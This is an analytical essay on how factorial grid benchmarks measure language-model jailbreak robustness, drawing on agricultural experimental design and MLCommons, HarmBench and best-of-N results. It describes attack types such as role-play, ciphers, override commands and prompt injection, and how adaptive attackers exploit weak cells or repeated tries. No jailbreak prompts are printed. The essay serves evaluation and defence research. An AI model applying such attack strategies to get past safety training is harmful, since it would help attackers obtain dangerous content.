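# Factorial designs in safety evaluation and what they miss about adaptive attackers

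## What is a factorial safety benchmark?

A factorial safety benchmark tests how often a language model gives harmful answers when requests for different kinds of harm are combined with known tricks for getting a model to cooperate. The harms might include weapons, fraud or hate, and the tricks might include asking the model to play a character or writing the request in a cipher. Testers apply every trick to requests for every harm, send the results to the model and count the unsafe answers in each combination. Statisticians developed the design in the 1920s and 1930s to study how crops respond to several treatments at once, and some of its assumptions still reflect that agricultural use.

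### Defences, attacks and scores

Language models learn some dangerous things from the very large collections of text they are trained on, so developers add defences. In refusal training, a developer shows the model harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. A safety filter is separate software, often a second model, that reads the user's request or the model's answer and blocks whatever it classes as harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) rates filters as very effective against misuse but adds that some attacks still get past them.

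A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it would normally refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts hand-made jailbreaks by the reason they work. Some exploit a conflict between two things the model has learned. For example, a role-play request sets the model's tendency to follow instructions and adopt a persona against its training to refuse. Others rewrite the request in a form that the model can read but that its safety training never covered, such as Morse code or a less common language. Both kinds can be reused. Anyone can put the same role-play frame around a question about explosives or a question about fraud. A repeatable transformation like this is an *attack operator*.

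Prompt injection is a different attack and often has a different victim. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and the model reads them while doing a task for someone else. NIST attributes the weakness to models receiving instructions and data through the same channel.

Testers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that a judge (a person or another model) scores as producing the unsafe result. This rate means little without a *threat model*, which describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. For example, an attacker who has a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, can retrain it to stop refusing, which an attacker with only a chat window can't do. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who has only a chat window, sends one text message per attempt and can't see the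 model's internals.

### Why statisticians cross their factors

In experimental design, harm category and attack operator are called *factors*. Weapons and hate are *levels* of harm category, and role-play and cipher are levels of attack operator. A *cell* is one combination of levels, such as weapons requests under role-play. A *full factorial* design fills every cell, and a safety benchmark that fully crosses these two factors is a *grid benchmark*. Maple and colleagues keep the factors separate because a harm category describes an outcome and an operator describes a route to it, and one route can lead to many outcomes.

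The idea of filling every cell is old. *Complex Experiments* (Yates, 1935) describes an 1852 barley trial at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, with strips of mineral fertiliser running one way and strips of nitrogen running across them. The statistical theory came later, after the station invited a young mathematician, Ronald Fisher, to go through its records in 1919. *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"* (Speed, 1990) traces the first published analysis of variance, with separate terms for main effects and interactions, to a 1923 paper by Fisher and Mackenzie. *The arrangement of field experiments* (Fisher, 1926) then set out the general principles. In it, Fisher called the common advice to ask Nature one question at a time "wholly mistaken". According to Speed, Fisher could not yet name an experiment that anyone had successfully designed and analysed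 on his principles.

Frank Yates, who worked with Fisher's methods at Rothamsted, made the practical case for factorial designs. Suppose a crop is new to a country, and one team looks for the best fertiliser while another looks for the best variety. The fertiliser team runs its trials on the variety it thinks best, but three years later the variety team announces that a different one is clearly superior. The fertiliser results may no longer hold. The fertiliser team can reply that varieties probably respond alike, but it has never checked. It can also object that the variety team grew everything at a level of manure that nobody will now recommend. If the two teams had grown every variety at every level of nitrogen, they would know whether the varieties respond alike. Yates points out that they would also have used less land, since each plot would count towards both the comparison of varieties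 and the comparison of fertilisers.

### A two-by-two example

The table below shows results for an imaginary model. Each cell gives the share of its requests that draw an unsafe answer, and every cell has the same number of requests.

| | Weapons | Hate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Role-play | 22% | 20% | 21% |
| Average | 12% | 19% | 15.5% |

A *main effect* is the effect of changing one factor, averaged over the levels of the other. Role-play raises the weapons rate by 20 points and the hate rate by 2, so its main effect is (20 + 2) / 2 = 11 points. The hate rate is 16 points higher than the weapons rate on plain requests and 2 points lower under role-play, so the main effect of harm category (hate minus weapons) is (16 − 2) / 2 = 7 points.

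An *interaction* is how much the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. Role-play adds 20 points on weapons and 2 on hate, a difference of 18. Yates halves this difference to give main effects and interactions the same precision, so the interaction is 9 points by his convention. With no interaction, role-play would have added the average of 11 points in both columns.

The overall average of 15.5% leaves out most of what matters. This model refuses weapons requests very reliably until somebody asks in character, and then it does slightly worse on weapons than on hate. The row averages are not much better. They rise from 10% to 21%, but they would do the same for a second model on which role-play adds 11 points everywhere, taking weapons from 6.5% to 17.5% and hate from 13.5% to 24.5%. The two models also have the same column averages and the same Resilience Gap of 11 points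 (MLCommons' name for the fall in the safe-response rate between plain and attacked requests), even though a developer would want to repair them differently.

A tester who varied one factor at a time would make an even larger error. Starting from a rate of 18% for plain hate requests, the tester would find that adding role-play raises the rate by 2 points and that switching to plain weapons requests lowers it by 16. The tester would then predict a rate of 18 + 2 − 16 = 4% for weapons requests under role-play, but the true rate is 22%.

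Yates stressed that the statistician imposes the additive rule provisionally and does not find it in the data. Many analysts use odds instead of adding percentage points. Role-play multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer by about 14 for weapons and about 1.1 for hate, so the interaction is still present on the odds scale, though a milder one might not be. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), a study of jailbreaks across languages, uses the odds scale and allows the effect of language to vary with both the attack technique and the harm category.

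Detecting an interaction also takes a lot of data. If the table came from 100 independent requests per cell, the standard error on the 18-point difference would be about 7 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. With 24 per cell, it would be about 14 points, and the difference could easily be noise. Yates had the same problem in an experiment on peas. Nitrogen raised the combined yield of six plots by 47.8 pounds without potash and by 19.6 pounds with it, but the plots varied too much for him to call the interaction significant. He recommended using the average response, but warned that, if the interaction was real, an experimenter who had tried nitrogen only on ground already treated with potash would have dismissed its effect as trivial. The average is a sensible guide for a farmer choosing a fertiliser, but less so for a safety tester, because an attacker can search for the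 cell where the model is weakest.

### Confounding and partial grids

Full grids quickly become large. Ten harm categories, ten operators and ten languages make 1,000 cells, and 50 requests in each make 50,000 answers to judge. The obvious way to reduce that number is to give each request only one operator. Suppose a tester does this with the imaginary model, and all the weapons requests happen to use role-play while all the hate requests are sent plain. The rates are 22% for weapons and 18% for hate. The 4-point gap is the main effect of role-play (up 11) plus the main effect of asking about weapons instead of hate (down 7), but the two rates alone are not enough to separate these effects. If the tester had swapped the operators, the rates would have been 2% for weapons and 20% for hate, an 18-point gap that mixes the same two effects with one sign reversed. Statisticians call effects that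 a design mixes in this way *confounded*.

A subtler version of the problem remains even when both categories get both operators, because requests differ in how blatant they are. If each request gets only one operator and the more blatant requests mostly land in the plain group, role-play will look more effective than it is. Assigning operators at random, which was Fisher's remedy for uneven soil, turns this bias into random error, which shrinks as the number of requests grows. A tester can also send each request both ways to compare two wordings of it, as Maple and colleagues do with their plain and attacked versions.

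Experimenters sometimes confound effects on purpose. Yates's pea trial had phosphate as a third factor, which made eight combinations, and soil can vary more across eight plots than across four. He divided the combinations between two blocks of four so that the difference between blocks was mixed up only with the three-way interaction, and not with any main effect or two-way interaction. A *fractional factorial* design, which David Finney introduced in 1945, leaves out some of the combinations.

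Running only some of the cells can make two effects indistinguishable. Suppose the imaginary benchmark also varies language, with English and Swahili as the levels, and the tester runs only four of the eight cells: weapons in English under role-play, hate in Swahili under role-play, plain hate in English and plain weapons in Swahili. The design looks balanced because each level of each factor still appears twice, but the calculation for the main effect of role-play is now identical to the one for the interaction between harm category and language. If the model is weak on weapons in English and on hate in Swahili, the tester will wrongly attribute those failures to role-play.

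Yates could accept losses of this kind because he had reason to think they were small. In field trials, he wrote, interactions among many factors are usually absent or small compared with the experimental error. Testers of language models have no comparable body of past experiments to support that assumption. One particular combination of operator, language and subject might be the only one that works, and a fractional design may well skip it.

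### The soil and the attacker

Fisher's methods assume that the soil in a field experiment does not respond to the design. Soil can vary a lot between plots, but not because of how the plots are laid out, and random assignment handles this kind of variation well. An attacker, however, may read a refusal, guess what triggered it and send something else.

Even an attacker who stays inside the grid chooses cells instead of sampling them at random. Somebody who wants weapons advice from the imaginary model will use role-play, where the rate is 22%, compared with averages of 12% for weapons and 15.5% overall. Attackers can also use methods outside the grid. Yates observed in *A Fresh Look at the Basic Principles of the Design and Analysis of Experiments* that a test for an average effect over all possible levels of a factor is relevant only if the levels in the experiment are something like a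 random sample of them. The operators in a benchmark are not a random sample of all possible operators. Maple and colleagues took theirs from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and developed no new ones.

A narrow margin of error does not help with this. Speed similarly complains that field trials run on Fisher's lines measure the variation between plots within one experiment very carefully, when the variation from year to year is frequently far larger. For a benchmark, the comparable variation comes from changes in operators from one year to the next. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can find. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing "cat and mouse" game in which developers train against known weaknesses and attackers look for others.

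A bad score in one cell of the grid shows a real weakness. A good score is harder to interpret. The model might have a general ability to recognise harmful requests however people disguise them, which should carry over to unlisted operators. Or it might just be familiar with the dozen or so operators on the list. Those operators are typically *static attacks*, which the tester fixes in advance and doesn't change in response to the model. An *adaptive attack* changes based on the target's defence, its responses or both. Does a model that scores well against static attacks also hold up against adaptive ones?

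## How are current grids built, and what do they report?

MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Benchmark in October 2026. The paper by Maple and colleagues describes almost every stage of building the grid, including a few that went wrong. Eight models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of plain harmful requests and to 18.65% of the same requests under attack. Both percentages depend heavily on how the researchers picked the requests, the attacks and the judge.

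### The rows and columns of version 1.0

The rows are 11 harm categories ("hazards" in MLCommons' vocabulary), from violent crime and weapons to defamation and privacy. The researchers dropped a twelfth category, specialised advice on subjects such as medicine and law, because MLCommons' standard allows full answers there if the model adds a disclaimer, and someone who jailbreaks a model will ignore the disclaimer.

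Each category has 24 *seed requests*, the plain harmful requests that the attacks later transform. The researchers ran a public pool of about 12,000 requests on 12 models and kept those that drew an answer the judge called unsafe from at least two models, as some evidence that the request could elicit harmful material. From these, they took the 75 in each category that the most models had handled safely, and two reviewers chose 24 that were short, clear and easy to transform. The seeds are therefore requests that most models refuse and a few don't. This makes them reasonable for measuring the effect of an attack, but it also makes the plain rate of 11.08% a poor estimate of how often models fail on harmful requests in general.

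The columns come from version 0.7, a classification of attacks rather than a benchmark. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, criticize existing test sets for overrepresenting well-known jailbreak styles and omitting less visible ones, such as encodings. An auditor also can't check a claim of good coverage without a list of the attacks to be covered. Their list sorts single-message attacks by how they work into four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms, with each attack assigned to exactly one mechanism. Version 1.0 files an attack that combines several mechanisms under the dominant one, which keeps the labels consistent but gives combinations of operators no label of their own.

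Maple and colleagues implemented 12 attacks, with at least one in each of the eight categories but not one for every mechanism. They then had to leave out the "content framing and deception" attack because of a limitation in the judge, so the published results cover 11 attacks in seven categories.

For each attack, the researchers tried several documented configurations on about 15 development requests and kept the ones that worked best against three models. They meant to keep those models out of the main test, but one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, ended up in it. A version of the same model also helped write the prompts for one attack. The researchers warn that the gap measured for Qwen 2.5 7B may therefore be too large.

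All eight models have downloadable weights. The researchers ranked candidates by recent downloads and took at most one per developer in each of two size classes. Two of the ten they selected were lost when the hosting service changed its catalogue, which left three small models (up to 31 billion parameters) and five larger ones. Closed models such as Claude are absent, partly because their terms of service may forbid this kind of testing.

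Each model receives every seed in both plain and attacked form, under the same settings and in a fresh conversation. An automated judge made of several language models scores each answer from 0 to 2 on two scales. *Legitimization* is how far the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable, and *enablement* is how much practical help it gives. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe, so a model that condemns a crime and then gives usable instructions for it fails. For privacy and sexual content, only enablement counts.

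The main measure is the Resilience Gap, which is the safe-response rate on plain requests minus the rate under attack. For the whole benchmark, it is 88.92% − 81.35% = 7.57 percentage points. MLCommons also grades each model by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a reference model, the second-best of the small models on plain requests. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns a "Good". Only the top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute requirement, an unsafe rate of 0.1% or less.

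The threat model excludes adaptive interaction over several turns, and nobody revised an attack in response to a model's answers during the run. Some of the attacks search for effective wording by repeatedly querying a stand-in model, so the prompt is fixed before it reaches the model under test.

### What MLCommons does not disclose

In *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) built a full grid, applying every tactic to every seed so that no particular pairing could bias the score. The design of version 1.0 is less clear. The paper for that version withholds which attacks were applied to which seeds, and says only that each seed went through "one or more" transformations. Each invalid transformation was replaced with a prompt from a different attack in the same category.

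The grid was probably close to full. Maple and colleagues mention that one attack supplies roughly an eleventh of a model's attacked responses, which is what 11 evenly applied attacks would give. A complete crossing would produce 24 × 11 × 8 = 2,112 attacked responses in each harm category. The published unsafe rate under attack for child sexual exploitation, 14.78%, doesn't quite fit that total, since 312 unsafe responses would round to 14.77% and 313 to 14.82%. A handful of lost responses would explain the difference. If the attacks were assigned very unevenly, differences between harm categories would partly reflect which attacks each category received.

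The lack of results for individual cells matters more. Eleven harm categories, 11 attacks and eight models make 968 cells, but the published results are averages by harm category, by attack category and by model. These averages show main effects but not interactions. A reader can learn that role-play works well on average and that models fail fairly often on weapons requests under attack, but not whether role-play causes those failures, or in which models.

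MLCommons has reasons for this beyond keeping developers from training on the test. It treats publication as irreversible and judges each disclosure by the worst realistic harm. It also accepted a member organisation's condition that results this sensitive should come with margins of error, which aren't available in version 1.0 for each model in each category. The researchers plan to publish finer results later, except for weapons, where they expect never to publish anything more detailed than averages across all the models.

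### Results by harm, attack and model

The table below gives the published percentages. The counts in the second column are based on 192 plain responses per category, from 24 requests to each of eight models.

| Harm category | Unsafe plain responses (of 192) | Plain | Under attack | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 3 | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 7 | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
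| Non-violent crimes | 17 | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 |
| Sex-related crimes | 14 | 7.29% | 16.87% | 9.58 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 10 | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Intellectual property | 27 | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Defamation | 22 | 11.46% | 19.74% | 8.29 |
| Hate | 34 | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 34 | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 27 | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
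| Sexual content | 39 | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| Overall | 234 of 2,112 | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The attacks narrowed the differences between harm categories. Rates of unsafe answers range from 1.56% to 20.31% for plain requests, but only from 14.78% to 22.66% for attacked ones. Categories with lower plain rates therefore tend to have larger gaps between the two rates, and the correlation between plain rate and gap is −0.91. Some of that correlation is automatic, because the gap is calculated by subtracting the plain rate. Maple and colleagues add that the categories models refuse most often also have the most refusal behaviour for an attack to get around. The attacked rate is probably more useful to somebody worried about weapons, because models that nearly always refused plain weapons requests gave unsafe answers to more than one in six disguised ones.

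The differences between attacks are larger. Role-play and templates drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format 32.8%. Encoding tricks, direct commands to override the rules and two kinds of small textual change did so between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time, not far above the plain rate. If the 11 attacks count equally, one attack from each of the two strong categories would together account for about 4.2 of the 7.57 points.

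Low rates for encodings don't necessarily mean that models have learned to refuse them. A weak model may reply with something harmless because it can't read the cipher. Maple and colleagues point to earlier research that found a capability threshold for such attacks. Below the threshold, the model can't follow the disguised request, and above it, the attack works unless safety training has covered the disguise.

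The overall gap of 7.57 points also averages over two very different groups of models. The three small models have a mean gap of about 21 points. If all eight models count equally, the gaps of the five large ones must add up to about 8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21 = −2.4 points, which puts their mean slightly below zero. A gap of 7.57 points is therefore not typical of the models in this benchmark. The researchers treat the difference between sizes as preliminary because it rests on only three small models and five large ones.

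### Models that look safer under attack

Three of the large models have negative gaps: Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. These models gave unsafe answers less often when somebody was trying to jailbreak them. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B has a small positive gap of 3.3 points.

Maple and colleagues offer several explanations and say that their data can't separate them. The models may really be robust. They may fail to decode or follow a transformed request. The judge may misread an obfuscated answer and pass harmful text as safe. Or the models may recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse it, whatever request it contains.

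Failure to understand the request seems the weakest general explanation. It fits ciphers much better than role-play, which any of these models can read, and it should affect small models more than large ones. It is more plausible that a model refuses anything that looks like a jailbreak, since a developer can train for this using published attacks. Maple and colleagues note that such a model might also refuse harmless requests in the same wrapper, and say they may test the two kinds of refusal separately in future. A fairly simple experiment would be to put harmless requests through the same 11 attacks and count the refusals. The result matters for predicting resistance to new attacks, since familiarity with old templates may not carry over.

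Chance may explain some of the small gaps. One model's plain rate comes from 264 responses, so at 11% its standard error is about 1.9 points. A gap of two or three points in either direction is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. Using the same seeds in both conditions should reduce the error somewhat, but the sample is still small.

A model with a negative gap can also have a serious weakness. For example, a hypothetical model might give unsafe answers to 12% of plain requests, 25% of requests under one role-play attack and 8% under each of ten other attacks. Its average under attack is (25 + 10 × 8) / 11 = 9.5%, so its Resilience Gap is −2.5 points. The benchmark would record an improvement even though an attacker who used role-play would raise the failure rate from 12% to 25%. Goel and colleagues saw the same dilution in version 0.5, where a few tactics had a large effect but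 weaker ones pulled the average down. They also found that every tactic but one made at least one model safer.

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their grades do not assess risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and any unsafe rate above zero might be similarly dangerous.

### Three unsafe responses

The plain rate of 1.56% for violent crimes is three unsafe responses out of 192. A standard 95% interval (Wilson's method) runs from about 0.5% to 4.5%. This interval is too narrow because it treats the 192 responses as independent, when they come from only 24 requests. If answers to the same request have a correlation of 0.2, the 192 responses carry about as much information as 80 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 0.3% to 7.2%.

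Sampling error is unlikely to explain the large gaps. The rate for violent crimes, for example, rose to 16.67% under attack, well outside either interval. The four smallest gaps in the table are for hate, privacy, self-harm and sexual content. In these categories, the standard error of the plain rate alone is between 2.5 and 2.9 points, so all four gaps lie within two standard errors of zero. Sampling error could therefore explain the apparent improvement on sexual content.

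Every violent-crimes seed had drawn at least two unsafe answers from the 12 screening models, a rate of at least 16.7%, but the rate in the main run was 1.56%. A safer set of models could account for some of the fall. Choosing seeds that at least two models failed on also selects for bad luck and for mistakes by the judge, and neither is likely to repeat in full. The rate fell across the whole benchmark too, from at least 16.7% in screening to a plain rate of 11.08%.

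### An impossible error rate

Maple and colleagues checked their automated judge against 859 human-labelled responses. The judge misclassified 16.4% of the unsafe responses as safe and 37.9% of the safe responses as unsafe. They had tuned it to miss as little harm as possible, accepting more false alarms.

The false-alarm rate can't be right for the benchmark's own responses. Suppose a share *p* of the responses is truly unsafe. A judge with these error rates catches 83.6% of them and wrongly flags 37.9% of the rest, so the share it flags is

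0.836*p* + 0.379(1 − *p*) = 0.379 + 0.457*p*

This can't fall below 37.9%, even if no model gives an unsafe answer. Yet the judge flagged only 18.65% of responses under attack and 11.08% of responses to plain requests. Solving for *p* gives −42% under attack and −59% on plain requests.

Sampling error is far too small to reconcile the figures. Even if only 100 of the 859 labelled responses had been safe, the standard error on 37.9% would be about 5 points. So the judge must have behaved differently on the benchmark than on the labelled set. If it flags unsafe answers more often than safe ones, its false-alarm rate on attacked responses was at most 18.65%, about half the published 37.9%.

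The two sets probably contain different mixes of responses. A flat refusal is easy to recognise as safe, but a story or a half-answer is much harder. If the labelled set had fewer flat refusals among its safe responses, its false-alarm rate would be higher. The labelled set also came from only 15 seed requests and had no examples of two attacks added later.

This is mildly good news about the judge, but it leaves the benchmark without a usable error rate. Nobody can use the 16.4% and 37.9% figures to correct the reported unsafe rate of 18.65%, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

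The Resilience Gap has the same problem if the judge makes different mistakes on plain and attacked responses. Suppose the true unsafe rate is 5% in both conditions and the judge catches 83.6% of unsafe answers. If its false-alarm rate is 7.3% on plain requests and 15.2% under attack, the reported unsafe rates will be 11.08% and 18.65%, and the entire 7.57-point gap will come from judge error. Judge error is unlikely to explain the whole gap in practice, but role-play attacks produce fiction that a judge could mistake for endorsement.

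Measuring the judge's errors separately for each type of attack would help. When MLCommons (2026) announced version 0.7, it warned that an overall error rate can hide a judge's blind spots. Version 1.0 still reports only one overall pair of error rates. It argues that grading models relative to a reference corrects for errors common to all of them, but concedes that this won't correct for errors that vary by model or attack.

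The human labels also have limits. Nine reviewers scored the first 40 responses, and their reliability was 0.88 on the final verdict but only 0.54 on legitimization and 0.63 on enablement. One person labelled the remaining responses.

The same arithmetic gives a different answer for the attacked responses in version 0.5. Its judge missed 17.1% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones, and it flagged 39.93% of responses under attack. Those numbers are compatible, but they imply that about 19% of the attacked responses were actually unsafe, less than half the reported rate. Goel and colleagues say the judge was less accurate than they would accept in a version 1.0 benchmark.

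### Other ways to build a grid

HarmBench, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues released in 2024, crosses a list of harmful behaviours with a set of automated attack methods. Some of those methods try a prompt on the target model, measure how close it came to working and revise it, so the column for one method can contain different prompts for different models. The benchmark is therefore partly adaptive, but its designers fix the search procedures in advance rather than redesigning them for each new defence.

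SORRY-Bench crosses unsafe topics with linguistic mutations. It rewrites each unsafe request in other dialects, languages, persuasive styles or ciphers and checks whether the model still refuses. It puts more emphasis than MLCommons' grid on ordinary variation in language, much of which a user might produce without meaning to attack the model.

These benchmarks also count success differently. As Maple and colleagues explain, HarmBench uses specialised classifiers that return a yes or no. StrongREJECT also scores how specific and convincing the harmful answer is. It argues that yes-or-no scoring overstates the success of attacks that stop a model from refusing but produce nothing useful. A 30% attack success rate on one benchmark therefore can't be compared directly with 30% on another.

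The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026) points out that a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. The index therefore averages how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless requests related to the same type of harm, giving more weight to refusal. It combines five tests. One builds on *FORTRESS* (2025), which pairs 500 adversarial prompts with benign counterparts. Another, developed by the firm, checks whether models still refuse harmful requests when common adversarial techniques are used.

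Scoring harmless requests improves on the Resilience Gap because it penalizes excessive refusal. But it would distinguish a robust model from one that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak only if the harmless requests were disguised in the same way as the harmful ones.

The index also confounds models with their safety filters. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models locally without any safety filter. This is realistic, since somebody who downloads a model can leave the filter off. But if a closed model scores better than an open-weight one, readers can't tell from the score whether the model or its filter made the difference.

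### The case for grids

Despite these problems, the main argument for more benchmarks of this kind is that the usual alternative has been a patchwork of developers' own tests. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in *HELM Safety*, looked at 24 prominent models and five safety benchmarks and found that most of the combinations had no published result, including all five for GPT-4o. They also cite a survey which found that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, of which only 12 had been used in evaluating state-of-the-art models by March 2024. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), nearly all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but results on responsible-AI benchmarks remain sparse.

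A common grid at least gives every model the same requests, attacks and judge. In version 0.5, this was enough to show that models were broadly less safe under attack. The average safe-response rate of 39 text models fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, no model scored better, and 35 received a lower grade. The judge's errors make the size of the fall uncertain, but a customer choosing between models still learns more from these results than if each developer reported on a test of its own choice.

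Shared definitions also help with reproducibility. When Maple and colleagues implemented published attacks, they sometimes couldn't reproduce the reported success rates, partly because some studies counted any answer without an explicit refusal as a success, while others required the answer to achieve the harmful purpose. Version 1.0 uses one written standard throughout and records the model versions and settings. Outsiders can't rerun it because MLCommons keeps the prompts private, but authorised auditors can inspect the evidence.

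A grid can also help developers diagnose a model's weaknesses. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* stresses that models differ widely in which tactics work on them, so no single defence will suit them all. A developer with the full results could see that its model fails on privacy requests in one format and on weapons requests in another, and could then check whether fixing one cell had worsened the results in neighbouring cells. An overall success rate from a team of human attackers wouldn't provide this detail. The public benefits much less because MLCommons publishes averages.

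Repeating a grid should show whether models are improving, but only if the grid stays the same. The Resilience Gap fell from 19.81 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0, but Maple and colleagues warn against treating that as progress, because the models, seeds, attacks and judge all changed. The harm categories also ranked very differently in the two versions. Hate had the largest gap in version 0.5, at 25.71 points, and the fourth smallest in version 1.0. Violent crimes went from slightly below average to the largest gap. The rank correlation between the two sets of gaps is only about 0.3 over the 11 shared categories, and it turns slightly negative without self-harm and sexual content, which had the smallest gaps both times. To track change between versions, MLCommons would have to keep part of the old grid and run it on new models alongside the new grid.

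Grids test many combinations with little human effort. Version 0.5 applied 19 tactics to 1,200 requests on 39 models, which works out at nearly 890,000 responses to attacks, and a machine can collect and judge all of them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, covers only four models, but estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. A grid can be much larger because its prompts are ready before the test begins, so nobody has to study one answer before writing the next prompt.

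## What does an adaptive attacker do that a grid does not?

A grid benchmark's main score is an average, but an attacker needs only one unsafe answer and can choose how to look for it.

### The mean and the maximum

Take a model whose defences stay fixed, and let *p*(*g*, *a*) be the chance that attack operator *a* gets an unsafe answer for goal *g* in one try. A grid with *G* goals and *A* operators estimates the mean of *p* over its cells:

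mean = (1 / *GA*) Σ *p*(*g*, *a*)

An attacker who has one goal *g* and can afford *B* tries wants a maximum instead:

max P(*s* succeeds on *g*), over all strategies *s* that use at most *B* tries

A strategy is any plan for how to use those tries. The attacker can repeat one operator, mix several, or choose what to send next based on the model's last answer.

The gap between the mean and the maximum has four parts, which appear if the attacker's options widen one step at a time.

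| New option for the attacker | Can a tester compute its effect from grid data? |
|---|---|
| Choose the best tested operator | Yes, with results for individual cells |
| Repeat attempts | Only if the grid sent each request several times |
| Combine operators | Only for combinations that the grid tested |
| Use feedback to find operators outside the grid | No |

No step can lower the attacker's chances, because the attacker can always ignore a new option.

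Nobody can compute the maximum success rate over all possible attacks. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that any text might be an attack on a language model, so researchers have no meaningful way to bound the space of attacks. A successful search shows that the maximum is at least as high as the rate it found, but a search may fail only because the searcher was unlucky or unimaginative.

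### From 2% to 89% with the same ten operators

Suppose a grid tests ten operators. Nine never succeed and one succeeds 20% of the time, so the mean success rate is 2%. If tries are independent, an attacker who uses the successful operator ten times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, without inventing a new operator.

An attacker with only ten tries does have to know which operator to use. Somebody who picks one at random for each try succeeds only 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18% of the time. But the right operator is easy to learn if people share working jailbreaks, and an attacker who can make 100 tries doesn't need to know it, because ten tries with each operator give the same 89%.

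A tester who has the results for each cell can look up the best operator, but its observed success rate is usually higher than its true rate. Suppose ten operators each have a true success rate of 10%, and the tester tries each one on 24 requests, which is the number of seed requests per harm category in MLCommons' benchmark. The highest observed rate will be about 20% on average. The tester can avoid this bias by choosing the operator on half of the requests and measuring its success on the other half.

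The attack that works best on one try may not work best over many. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini against random changes to the letters of a request and against a model trained to write adversarial text. The random changes did worse on a single try but were ahead by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries they had succeeded on 93% of requests, against 75% for the trained attacker. Rankings of models can change too. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that Gemma 3 1B looked more robust than Llama 3.1 8B to one attack when they sampled a single answer, but less robust when they sampled 50. A grid with one try per cell would have ranked both pairs wrongly for an attacker who can try many times.

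### When the same requests keep failing

The 89% figure assumes that every try has the same 20% chance of success. But 20% is an average over many requests, and the model may refuse some of them almost every time. The table shows four ways to get the same average.

| How the 20% average arises | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 20% chance | 20% | 89% | 100% |
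| Chances vary widely and many are close to zero | 20% | 61% | 87% |
| Half the requests have a 40% chance and half have none | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| A fifth of requests always succeed and the rest never do | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The second row uses a beta distribution, a standard way to describe how probabilities vary, with parameters 0.5 and 2. If tries on each request are independent, the highest possible success rate after ten tries with this average is 89%. The rate is lower if the chance of success varies between requests, because extra tries add nothing for requests that have already succeeded and do little for those with almost no chance. These four models can't be distinguished using a grid that sends each request once.

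Real defences can depart a long way from the assumption that all requests are equally vulnerable and all tries are independent. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tested two defences for Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open-weight models. SAGE tells the model to assess a request before answering it, and Llama Guard is a separate classifier that screens the request. SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and Llama Guard stopped 95.6%. On that assumption, 100 tries at each of 100 requests would have broken about 18 requests under SAGE and 99 under Llama Guard. They actually broke 12 and 10.

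Zhang and colleagues attribute SAGE's leaks to the model writing the verdict itself. Its choice of words is partly random, so each attempt is a new chance of a wrong verdict. A separate classifier that always gives the same text the same verdict will keep blocking any text it has blocked once, so the attacker has to change the text. In a two-by-two experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, varying the text raised the number of requests broken under a classifier from 13 to 57 out of 100.

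A test can easily repeat one attempt and count it as many. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their own sets of 100 attempts was effectively a single attempt repeated, because the attack text never changed and they had switched off most of the model's randomness. They now recommend counting the distinct responses the attempts produce.

### Forecasting from small samples

A tester who can make only 100 tries per request may want to know what an attacker could do with 10,000. Research on this grew quickly after *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which described an attack that makes small random changes to a request until one version works. When the researchers sent successful text prompts again at the normal level of randomness, the prompts worked only about 30% of the time, so luck accounted for much of the success. But the success rate kept rising with the number of tries, and the share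 of requests for which no version had worked fell roughly as a power law.

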